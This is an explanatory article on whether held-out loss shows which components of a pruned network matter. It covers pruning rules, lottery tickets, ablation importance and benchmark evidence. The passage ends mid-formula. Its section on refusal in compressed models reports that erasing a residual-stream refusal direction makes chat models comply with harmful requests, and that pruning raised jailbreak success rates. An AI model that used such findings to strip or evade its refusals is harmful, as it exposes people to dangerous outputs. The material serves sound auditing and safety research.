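# Does held-out loss show which components of a pruned network matter?

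## Pruning, held-out loss and component importance

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. The parts may be single weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or larger units, up to whole layers. Engineers then judge the smaller network by its held-out loss, the average error of its predictions on data not used in training. If the loss has barely changed, they consider the pruning successful.

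Held-out loss is a reasonable test of pruning when the goal is to save memory. But people often also conclude from it that the removed parts were unimportant, and that the parts whose removal would increase the loss most are the ones that matter. That conclusion needs its own evidence, and anyone deciding which parts of a pruned network to examine closely depends on it.

### The parts of a transformer

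Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its results back to them, so the vector at each position is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

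In each layer, several attention heads first run in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the output of one neuron, and uses a second matrix to write these outputs back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

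In symbols, with $h_{\ell}$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, gives the sum in this form, which leaves out a rescaling step. Deleting a head removes one term from the sum and slightly changes the stream that all later layers take as input. The effect on the final prediction is therefore the missing term plus whatever the later layers do differently without it.

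A component is any part of a network that one can remove or alter on its own, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a layer.

### Held-out loss and perplexity

For a language model the usual loss is cross-entropy. At each position in the held-out text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all $t$ positions:

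$$L = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Papers on language models often report perplexity, which is $e^{L}$. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example in which GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, has a perplexity of 16.44. That is a loss of 2.80 nats, or about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 16 tokens. A rise of 0.05 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.05, which in this example would raise it from 16.44 to roughly 17.3.

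The same page also gives 19.44 for the same model on the same text. The two figures differ only in how much preceding context the model has when it predicts each token, which changes the loss by 0.17 nats. A pruned network and its dense original (the network before pruning) therefore have to be compared under the same evaluation settings. How the text is split into tokens also matters, though pruning normally doesn't change that.

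Much of the older work on pruning concerns image classifiers, where researchers tend to report accuracy, the share of images the network labels correctly. Accuracy is coarser than loss because it does not change when a network becomes less confident in answers that are still right.

### Choosing what to remove

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, from structured pruning, which removes whole units. In their work, a unit is an attention head or an MLP channel (a neuron with its input and output weights). Structured pruning speeds up a network on ordinary hardware, while unstructured pruning saves time only with special software.

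Structured pruning removes whole heads and neurons, so someone inspecting the pruned network can list which ones are missing. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. At 50% sparsity (sparsity is the share of weights or components removed), it can leave every head in place with half its weights gone, in which case the inspector can only examine how each head has changed.

Magnitude pruning, one of three common rules for choosing which weights to prune, removes the weights closest to zero. It can compare weights within each layer or across the whole network, and the choice matters when layers differ greatly in size. One image network in the lottery-ticket experiments has 1,728 weights in its first convolutional layer and 2.35 million in its last, so cutting every layer by the same percentage may leave the small layer as a bottleneck.

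Random pruning removes weights chosen at random. It serves as a baseline for other pruning rules, not as a recommended way to compress a network. If it does as well as a rule that scores weights, at the same sparsity, the comparison gives no evidence that the scores improved the choice of which weights to remove.

The remaining rule is Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations", which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced. It starts from a weakness of magnitude pruning. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs, with a weight of 0.1 on an input that is typically around 50 and a weight of 1 on an input that is typically around 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.1. Yet that weight contributes about 5 to the sum, and the other contributes about 1. Wanda multiplies the two quantities. For the weight $W_{ij}$ from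 input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ collects the values of input $j$ over a small sample of text, the calibration data. Sun and colleagues use 128 sequences for this, and measure perplexity afterwards on separate, held-out text. Within the weights feeding each output, Wanda removes the lowest-scoring fraction. It works through the network from front to back, so each layer's scores already reflect the pruning of the layers before it.

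The score has an exact meaning. Deleting $W_{ij}$ alone changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ at each token, and $S_{ij}$ is the overall size of that change across the calibration text. For two weights $a$ and $b$ deleted together, the squared change is

$$S_a^2 + S_b^2 + 2\,W_a W_b\,(X_a \cdot X_b),$$

and Wanda ignores the last term. When two inputs carry nearly the same signal, that term can be large. With weights of opposite sign the two deletions may almost cancel, and with weights of the same sign they do more damage together than the separate scores suggest. So even in a single linear layer, a list of scores for parts taken one at a time can misjudge a set.

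None of these rules uses the held-out loss. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which takes Wanda as one of its two representative methods, describes most current one-pass methods as finding, layer by layer, a sparse matrix whose outputs on the calibration text stay close to those of the original. Wanda rates a weight as important if the output of the weight's own layer depends on it. The held-out loss, measured later, shows only how all the removals together affect the network's predictions. Other pruning methods do estimate the effect of each removal on the loss directly.

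### Rounds of pruning and recovery training

One-shot pruning scores the weights once and removes all the weights to be pruned in a single step. Iterative pruning removes a few weights, updates the network or the scores, and repeats. If each round removes 20% of the surviving weights, about 51% remain after three rounds and about 11% after ten. Recent work on language models also uses iterative pruning, including *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026).

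After pruning, engineers often train the network further to recover lost performance. This recovery training may be ordinary fine-tuning on text, or distillation, in which the pruned network learns to match the output probabilities of a stronger one. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compressed Polish language model, combines structured pruning with distillation. According to *OPTIMA* (2025), retraining a sparse language model requires billions of tokens, so many methods skip this step.

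What a good held-out loss can show depends on whether the pruned network had recovery training. Wanda alone doesn't change the weights it keeps, so if the loss stays low, the remaining original weights were enough. After recovery training, the deleted weights normally stay at zero, but the others have changed, and some may now perform functions that the deleted parts used to perform.

### The lottery-ticket procedure

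One line of research takes retraining much further by returning the pruned network to the start of its training. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can train alone to the same test accuracy in no more steps than the full network. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

1. Initialise the network at random and keep a copy of the starting weights, $\theta_0$.
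2. Train it to completion.
3. Prune the smallest-magnitude weights. Record the survivors in a mask $m$, a list with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed.
4. Rewind: return every surviving weight to its value in $\theta_0$.
5. Retrain the masked network with the mask fixed. For a sparser ticket, prune again and repeat.

The finished subnetwork counts as a winning ticket only if its accuracy after retraining matches the dense network's. Two controls help explain why a subnetwork succeeds. One keeps the mask but draws new random starting weights, which tests whether the pattern of connections is enough. The other keeps the number of weights but chooses their positions at random.

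Later work changed the rewinding step. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) return the surviving weights to their values from some step $k$ early in training, instead of to their initial values. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes another variant, which keeps the surviving weights at their trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, the plan for how large each training step should be.

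The procedure requires training the full network first, so it saves no training compute. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that it has not become a practical method, though they credit it with shaping how researchers think about sparsity. The procedure provides unusual evidence about importance because it tests which connections a network can learn with, and the trained network may have used its connections quite differently.

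### Circuits, ablation and audits

Researchers who study network internals look for circuits, which are sets of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out one identifiable behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of text that repeats itself, such as A B C A B, where the model should predict C. This requires two heads working together. One head copies each token's identity to the position after it. At the second B, a later head attends to the position marked as following an earlier B, which holds C, and raises C's probability.

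The standard way to test whether a component contributes to a behavior is ablation, which means replacing the component's output and measuring what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the two most common replacements. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output, which lowers the risk of giving later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. A researcher can also substitute the component's output from a different text. Removing a head by structured pruning amounts to a permanent zero ablation. A component's ablation importance is the rise in loss, or the change in another stated measure, when it is ablated. Joint ablation means ablating several components at once.

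Auditing a pruned network means closely examining chosen components to find out what they do and whether they are safe to rely on. This takes skilled people time, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads in addition to its neurons. Auditors therefore have to choose which components to examine, and held-out loss is the easiest guide to obtain.

### Three claims about loss and importance

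The statement that loss indicates importance can mean at least three things:

1. The removal claim: if the loss is unchanged after pruning, what was removed did not matter.
2. The preservation claim: if the loss is unchanged, the remaining parts work as they did before.
3. The ranking claim: the rise in loss when each part is removed puts the parts in the right order of importance.

People easily confuse low-impact parts of a network with redundant ones. A low-impact part does little, whereas a redundant part may do a great deal that something else in the network can also do. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) introduces pruning as the elimination of "redundant or low-impact weights", a common description that groups the two together.

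In an invented example, heads A and B supply the same piece of information, and either is enough. The dense network has a loss of 2.80 nats. Removing either head alone leaves the loss at 2.80, but removing both raises it to 3.10. If A is pruned, the removal claim implies that A did not matter, and it would have implied the same about B had B been pruned instead. Under the ranking claim, both heads belong at the bottom of the list. In the pruned network, however, ablating B raises the loss by 0.30 nats, so B may now belong near the top, although B itself has not changed. Kadem and Zheng trace this problem to an assumption of independence, that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present.

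The preservation claim is true in that example because B keeps doing exactly what it did before. It fails under compensation, where other components change their effect once A is gone and offset part of the damage. It can also fail after recovery training. The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. The transferability paper tests a practical version of the preservation claim by checking whether sparse autoencoders trained on the original model, which break its internal activity into more readable features, still work on the compressed model.

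The claim that loss can rank a network's components by importance has a long history in pruning. Salim and colleagues note that pruning decisions commonly rest on estimates of how much the loss would change if a part were removed. In a modest version of the claim, the ranking is specific to the text, loss and removal method used. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim, treating importance as "a structural property of the model" that depends little on the specific examples. If that were true, an auditor could use one ranking for every purpose.

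Barez and colleagues distinguish components that are necessary for a behaviour, because ablating them degrades it, from components that are sufficient, because they can produce it without the rest. If held-out loss is unchanged after pruning, the remaining components, with their current weights, are sufficient for average prediction on the held-out text. The unchanged loss does not show that each remaining component is necessary, or that the removed components did nothing in the original network.

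Different decisions also depend on different claims. An auditor who wants to reuse an old finding about the dense network, such as that a certain head helps it refuse dangerous requests, needs the preservation claim to hold for that head, and ranking heads by loss does not help. An auditor who has time to examine only twenty heads out of a thousand needs the ranking claim to hold for the behaviour being examined. Someone who hopes that pruning has deleted an unwanted ability needs evidence that it is gone, which is harder to get because, as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that the capability is absent.

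## What the loss of the whole network can and cannot show

An auditor usually first sees the pruned network's overall held-out loss next to that of the dense original. This loss is an average over every token in a test text, so the network can lose an ability entirely while the loss barely changes. But a large rise is good evidence of serious damage.

### Loss as a weighted average

Sort the held-out tokens into kinds, such as digits in a sum, words in Swahili, or the opening words of a reply to a dangerous request. If kind $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of the tokens and has mean loss $L_k$, then

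$$L = \sum_k f_k L_k, \qquad \Delta L = \sum_k f_k\,\Delta L_k.$$

Held-out loss weights each change by how often the kind of token it affects occurs in the test text, regardless of how much harm a failure would do. Anything missing from the text doesn't count, so performance on shifted data needs a separate test.

Suppose a behaviour involves one token in 100,000, and pruning raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. If the right token had a probability of 0.9 before pruning, it now has a probability of 0.006, so for practical purposes the behaviour is gone. The mean loss rises by only 0.00001 × 5 = 0.00005 nats. If the mean loss was 2.5 nats before, perplexity goes from 12.1825 to 12.1831. An improvement of 0.00005 nats on each of the other tokens would cancel this increase.

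The same formula limits how much damage a small rise in the overall loss can hide. If no kind of token has improved, the average loss on a kind that makes up a fraction $f$ of the tokens cannot have risen by more than $\Delta L / f$. An overall rise of 0.05 nats therefore allows a rise of up to 0.5 nats on a tenth of the tokens, or 5 nats on a hundredth. For one token in 100,000 the limit is 5,000 nats, which is too high to rule out any realistic damage.

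On ordinary text, a pruned model may well do better than the original in some kinds of context, and then the limit no longer holds. *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI coding agents compress language models, avoids this by using test text written by the original model. The expected rise in loss then equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's predictions are from the original's. This divergence is never negative, so gains in one context cannot cancel damage in another, though rare contexts still contribute little to the average.

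### Sampling error

A test text is a sample, so the measured loss has sampling error. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for a program that runs language models, reports a perplexity of 6.233 for LLaMA 3 8B on a standard test set, with an uncertainty of 0.038. This uncertainty is 0.006 nats of loss, about 120 times the effect in the example.

Comparing two models on the same tokens removes most of this error, since a hard passage is hard for both, but the effect in the example is still too small to detect. When the llama.cpp developers converted the same weights from one 16-bit number format to another, the mean loss changed by 0.0004 nats, eight times the effect of losing the behaviour. The uncertainty of that comparison was 0.00009 nats, and this uncertainty grows as the two models become less alike. The behaviour would also occur only about four times in a test set of 400,000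 tokens.

The same measurements also show that a small average change can include large changes on individual tokens. They concern quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. One version of LLaMA 3 8B with roughly 4 bits per weight had 2.8% higher perplexity than the original. For the median token, the probability of the correct answer barely changed. It fell by more than 56 percentage points for one token in a thousand, and rose by more than 27 for another one in a thousand.

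### Why large rises are informative

A rare kind of token can't raise the average loss much. For the behaviour in the example to add 0.67 nats on its own, its loss would have to rise by 67,000 nats. A rise of 0.67 nats in the average therefore has to come from common tokens, and a network that predicts common text badly will probably do most other things badly too.

Comparisons of pruned models support this. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, pruned Qwen3-8B to about 43% sparsity in three ways. Perplexity rose from 9.72 to 19.06 with the least damaging method (the 0.67-nat rise in loss mentioned above), and to 60.67 and 103.01 with the other two. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 77% to 57%, 36% and 31%, respectively. On FreebaseQA, which asks factual questions without answer options, it fell from 51% to 25%, 1.3%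 and 0.2%. The methods ranked in the same order on all three measures, both for this model and for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The *CompressionBench* results have a similar pattern. The agents had to compress a 27-billion-parameter model to fit in 8 GiB. The original had a perplexity of 3.22 and answered 74% of test questions correctly. The two compressed models with perplexities below 3.4 answered 66% and 69% correctly, while one with a perplexity of 6.06 answered 23% and one with a perplexity of 8.16 answered 9%.

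A rise in loss does not always mean a less useful model. The llama.cpp developers note that fine-tuning typically raises perplexity even though people rate the outputs more highly. In the experiments of *GRASPrune* (2026), a structured pruning method, the choice of text used to guide adjustments after pruning affected perplexity more than task accuracy. For an auditor, a large unexplained rise is a good reason to reject a pruned network or prune it less, but networks without such a rise are harder to judge.

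### Small differences and lost abilities

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights could have similar overall accuracy but disagree sharply on a small subset of images. For language models, *Compressing LLMs* (2023) introduced LLM-KICK, a set of harder tasks, because perplexity did not reflect changes in what compressed models could do. According to Kodathala and Vunnam, some pruned models in that benchmark lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

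More recent studies measure how often loss fails to reflect ability. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested the compressed models on financial tasks. Four of the methods are forms of quantization. The other two, SparseGPT and Wanda, prune half the weights, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. The tasks include classification, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and numerical questions, most of which require finding figures in a report and calculating with them. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 7.22.

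| Method | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions it misplaces GPTQ, which loses more points than AWQ and RTN despite having better perplexity. GPTQ and AWQ differ in loss by only 0.017 nats, though, so they are hard to rank, and both pruned models come last on every measure. But a single figure per model cannot show that Wanda lost twice as many points on numerical questions as on classification. Ye and colleagues also measured perplexity on WikiText, which supplied the text that guided the compression. This may make the methods that rely most on that text look better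 than they are.

Pruning can harm multi-step answers even when the loss barely rises, because small drops in the probability of each correct token compound. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct tokens in a row, and pruning lowers the probability of each from 0.99 to 0.97. The average loss per token rises by 0.02 nats, but if errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct solution falls from 61% to 22%.

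Loss can even improve while an ability declines. In one *CompressionBench* run, an agent working mainly with quantization and distillation reduced its model's excess perplexity over the original from 6.17% to 4.64%. Across the versions it trained, accuracy on 50 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K fell from 88% to 72% (44 correct answers to 36), while coding and trivia scores rose. This was one run out of 36, and the drop in accuracy is only about twice its standard error. The result makes it plausible that an ability can decline while loss improves, but it can't show how often this happens.

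*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) provides stronger evidence, which comes from pruning itself. Jha worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Removing half the experts from one such model, chosen using mostly coding text, raised perplexity by 2.1% on code and 131% on general chat, so someone who measured the loss only on code would have missed almost all the damage. The pruned model solved 90% of the problems in one coding benchmark, against 89% before, but lost 4.5 points on another.

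With heavier pruning, even a lower perplexity on code did not always mean that a model solved more coding problems. A version with a quarter of its experts had a lower perplexity on code than one with three eighths (5.45 against 5.89), but solved fewer problems (79% against 86%). Another of Jha's pruned models had a better perplexity than its unpruned original but solved 58 percentage points fewer problems. *FN-Prune* (2026), which also removes experts, achieved better perplexity than other compressed models but did not preserve performance equally well on every task.

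### Recognising an answer and producing it

Task benchmarks avoid some of these problems, but many are closer to held-out loss than they look. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator often computes the probability the model gives each option and takes the highest, so the model never has to write anything. In ordinary use, the model produces one token at a time and continues from its own output, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

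Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages, both as multiple choice and with written answers. To exclude errors the unpruned model already made, they looked at questions it had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, the model could still pick the right option but no longer write the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

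Asked when the Azores were discovered, the unpruned model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", but still chose the right option when given a list. The first token of the right answer had dropped to third place in the pruned model's predictions. Across all such cases, the median rank of that token was 3.5, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

These models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so a small shift in probabilities can change the output. If the right token falls from 0.35 to 0.30 while a wrong one rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the loss on that token increases by only 0.15 nats, but the model now picks the wrong token. Wen and colleagues tested whether the pruned models could still produce right answers by drawing ten random samples per question. Pruning reduced greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions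 with a right answer in at least one of the ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

This complicates the idea that pruning deletes knowledge. A wrong answer may mean that the parts that supply a fact are gone, or that they remain but something else now outweighs them. The results describe only behaviour, so they don't identify which parts are involved. They also vary by model. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning harmed multiple-choice answers at least as much as written ones.

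### A shared order of failure

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) found that different compression methods damage abilities in a similar order, so an auditor may not have to test each pruned network from scratch. They damaged eight models in seven ways, using Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and four random methods, such as adding noise to the weights or silencing neurons. They scored 16 tasks in four answer formats and registered their main predictions in advance.

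Their model of the damage has two ingredients. Let $c_m(d)$ be the share of its original above-chance score that a model keeps on task and format $m$ after damage $d$. Then

$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)},$$

where $h(d)$ is the strength of the damage, the same for every task, and $n_m$ is the fragility of that task in that format. When a task with $n_m = 1$ has kept half its score, one with $n_m = 2$ has kept a quarter.

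Within a model, tasks failed in much the same order under different instances of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under the compression methods also agreed with the order under random damage within a model, with a correlation of 0.875. Tasks failed earlier when the intact model scored the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. Models lost the ability to write an answer before the ability to choose one, in line with Wen and colleagues' results.

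Rare facts also failed before common ones. Under every kind of damage, a capital city was more likely to be lost if it seldom appears alongside its country in a large collection of training text. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, found a similar pattern in medical images, where accuracy on the rarer classes generally fell earlier and further. This is a problem for anyone relying on mean loss, because what fails first has the smallest weights $f_k$.

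A shared order does make some losses predictable. Wang and Bagci used fragilities measured under random damage, plus an estimate of $h$ from four tasks, to predict accuracy on other tasks after compression. Their median error was 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 from assuming that every task declines equally. Fragilities taken from other model families worked almost as well.

Wang and Bagci estimated the strength of the damage from accuracy on tasks with known answers, not from overall loss. They also tried signals that need no labelled answers, but none predicted the loss of correct content well in a new model, explaining at most 38% of the variation. If one strength governs all the damage, that helps an auditor choose what to test, but the auditor still has to run the tests.

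The loss of the whole network also has limits. Under GPTQ, the order did not carry over from one model to another (median correlation 0.095, against 0.92 for Wanda), and GPTQ was also the method out of place in the financial comparison. For long answers, such as worked solutions and code, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their expected position. Multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning, and *GRASPrune* likewise reported GSM8K scores near zero while scores on two simpler question sets declined gradually.

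### Refusal in compressed models

Refusing dangerous requests matters far more than its frequency in text suggests. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles and contains almost no replies to such requests, so loss measured on it gives refusal almost no weight.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) studies how refusal works inside compressed models. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, calculated by subtracting the stream's average vector over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. Erasing that direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

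Chhabra and Khalili repeated this on compressed versions of two Llama chat models. A single direction still controlled refusal in every version, but in four of the five pruned models the most effective direction came from a different layer or token position. Its cosine similarity with the original direction (1 means identical, 0 unrelated) ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in the pruned models and was at least 0.99 in the quantized models.

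Pruning also made the model less safe, though plain harmful requests did not always reveal this. The dense Llama 2 model complied with 16% of 100 such requests, and a version pruned with Wanda, using ordinary instructions as calibration data, complied with 17%. When the requests included text designed to overcome refusals, the dense model complied with 9% and the Wanda-pruned model with 24%. Magnitude pruning raised compliance with the plain requests to 60%.

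Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to the shifted direction, but their figures fit this explanation only loosely. When they calibrated Wanda on harmful requests instead, the direction was less similar to the original (0.35 instead of 0.54), yet the designed attacks succeeded less often, at 13%. The Llama 3 results show the same reversal. Some of the measured shift may also come from comparing vectors taken at different places in the network. Better evidence for the explanation is that strengthening the original direction in the weights of one layer reduced the designed attacks' success rate on the first Wanda model by 41% relative to its previous value.

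Unlike their study, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compares refusal with perplexity. It tests a method that stores the model's record of earlier tokens in fewer bits and doesn't change the weights. For most of the models tested, perplexity was still near its original value at settings where safe behaviour had already broken down. This is evidence about loss as a measure of safety, but only indirect evidence about pruning.

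An audit of a pruned chat model should therefore measure refusal directly, with attacks as well as plain requests. A monitor that reads the dense model's refusal direction also needs recalibrating, because pruning may change which direction controls refusal.

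## Scoring a component by the change in loss when it is removed

The loss of a whole network is a single number, so even when it reveals damage it does not point to the parts responsible. The usual next step is to ablate components one at a time and see how much the loss rises. For a network $M$ and a component $i$, the ablation importance is

$$I_i = L(M_{\setminus i}) - L(M),$$

where $M_{\setminus i}$ is the same network with component $i$ ablated, and both losses come from the same held-out text. If ablating a head raises the loss from 2.80 to 2.85 nats, the head's ablation importance is 0.05 nats. A negative value means that the network predicts better without the component. Since pruning can change a head's importance, an auditor has to take these measurements on the pruned network.

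### The case for the measure

Ablation removes a component and leaves all the other weights unchanged, so the removal must have caused any change in loss. Observing what a component responds to gives weaker evidence of its importance. Some units in image classifiers, for example, look important because they respond mostly to one class of image, such as dogs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared this selectivity with the damage from ablation. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, removing the more selective units tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428).

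The change in loss also has the same unit for every kind of component, so weights, heads and whole layers can be ranked in one list. Wanda's scores can't be used this way because Wanda compares them only among weights that feed the same output.

Ablation importance is exactly the change in loss from pruning a single component, and substitutes that take less compute can give different results. One substitute for whole layers is cosine similarity, which rates a layer as dispensable if the residual stream points in nearly the same direction before and after it. According to *PCC* (2026), a layer-pruning paper, methods based on cosine similarity tend to remove consecutive layers, while methods based on perplexity remove layers spread through the network. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that cosine similarity often misstates a layer's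 importance, and that choosing layers by the measured loss of accuracy produced better pruned models.

Ablation rankings can also be very repeatable. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and measured the log-probability of the right word as the model continued a repeated sequence of four random words. The head rankings from the two halves of the examples had a correlation of 0.974. Ablating each of the five heads that ranked highest on the first half lowered the log-probability on the second half by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads.

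### Early results

The first systematic ablations of attention heads showed that most heads barely mattered by this measure. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed 96 heads one at a time from a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it. In the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in another translation model, which lowered BLEU by only 0.15. Heads with specialised roles, many of them linguistically recognisable, were pruned last.

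Removing neurons had larger effects in a much smaller network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ablated neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits and has only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points.

Redundant units also score near zero, so *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single-unit ablation may explain why studies of selective units reached conflicting conclusions.

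### The size of the unit and the point of removal

Ranking a network's heads can give a different impression of it than ranking its layers. Michel and colleagues could remove most heads in a translation model individually with little loss of quality. But when they kept only the best head in the last layer linking the translation to the source sentence, quality fell by 13.56 BLEU.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two unit sizes across six tasks and five language models. For each task, they estimated which units contributed most, first among attention heads and MLP blocks and then among individual MLP neurons, and ablated the resulting set. With heads and blocks, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set, or by 5.4 points more with a second way of estimating contributions. The sets for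 different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

Neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but the important neurons changed from one example to the next. Neurons that were important in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example. For heads and blocks, the figure was 78% to 89%. For an auditor interested in one behaviour, a list of heads and blocks may therefore consist mostly of parts that every task uses, while a list of neurons may depend heavily on the examples.

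Researchers can also remove the wrong thing. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream. To ablate one head, researchers must zero its slice before this multiplication. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, which removes a mixture of contributions from all the heads. The importance scores from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap.

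### What to put in the component's place

Each possible replacement for a component's output removes something different. Write the output of head $h$ on input $x$ as its average plus a variation that depends on the input:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x).$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both a head's mean output and its deviation from that mean, $\delta_h(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. If a head writes almost the same vector on every input, mean ablation changes almost nothing, but zero ablation may do serious damage because later layers lose a constant they depend on.

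A third option is resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation instead uses a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with other names. This disturbs the network less than resampling does, but someone has to design suitable pairs for each task, and the replacement still carries some information about the original input.

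For the most important components, the choice between zero and mean ablation may not matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. But both studies ablated groups of components already selected as important, and a complete ranking also has to order the many components with small effects.

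### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that the usual replacements cause two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance.

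Their method replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. Let $M_A(x,a)$ be the network's prediction on input $x$ when component $A$ outputs $a$. The constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big),$$

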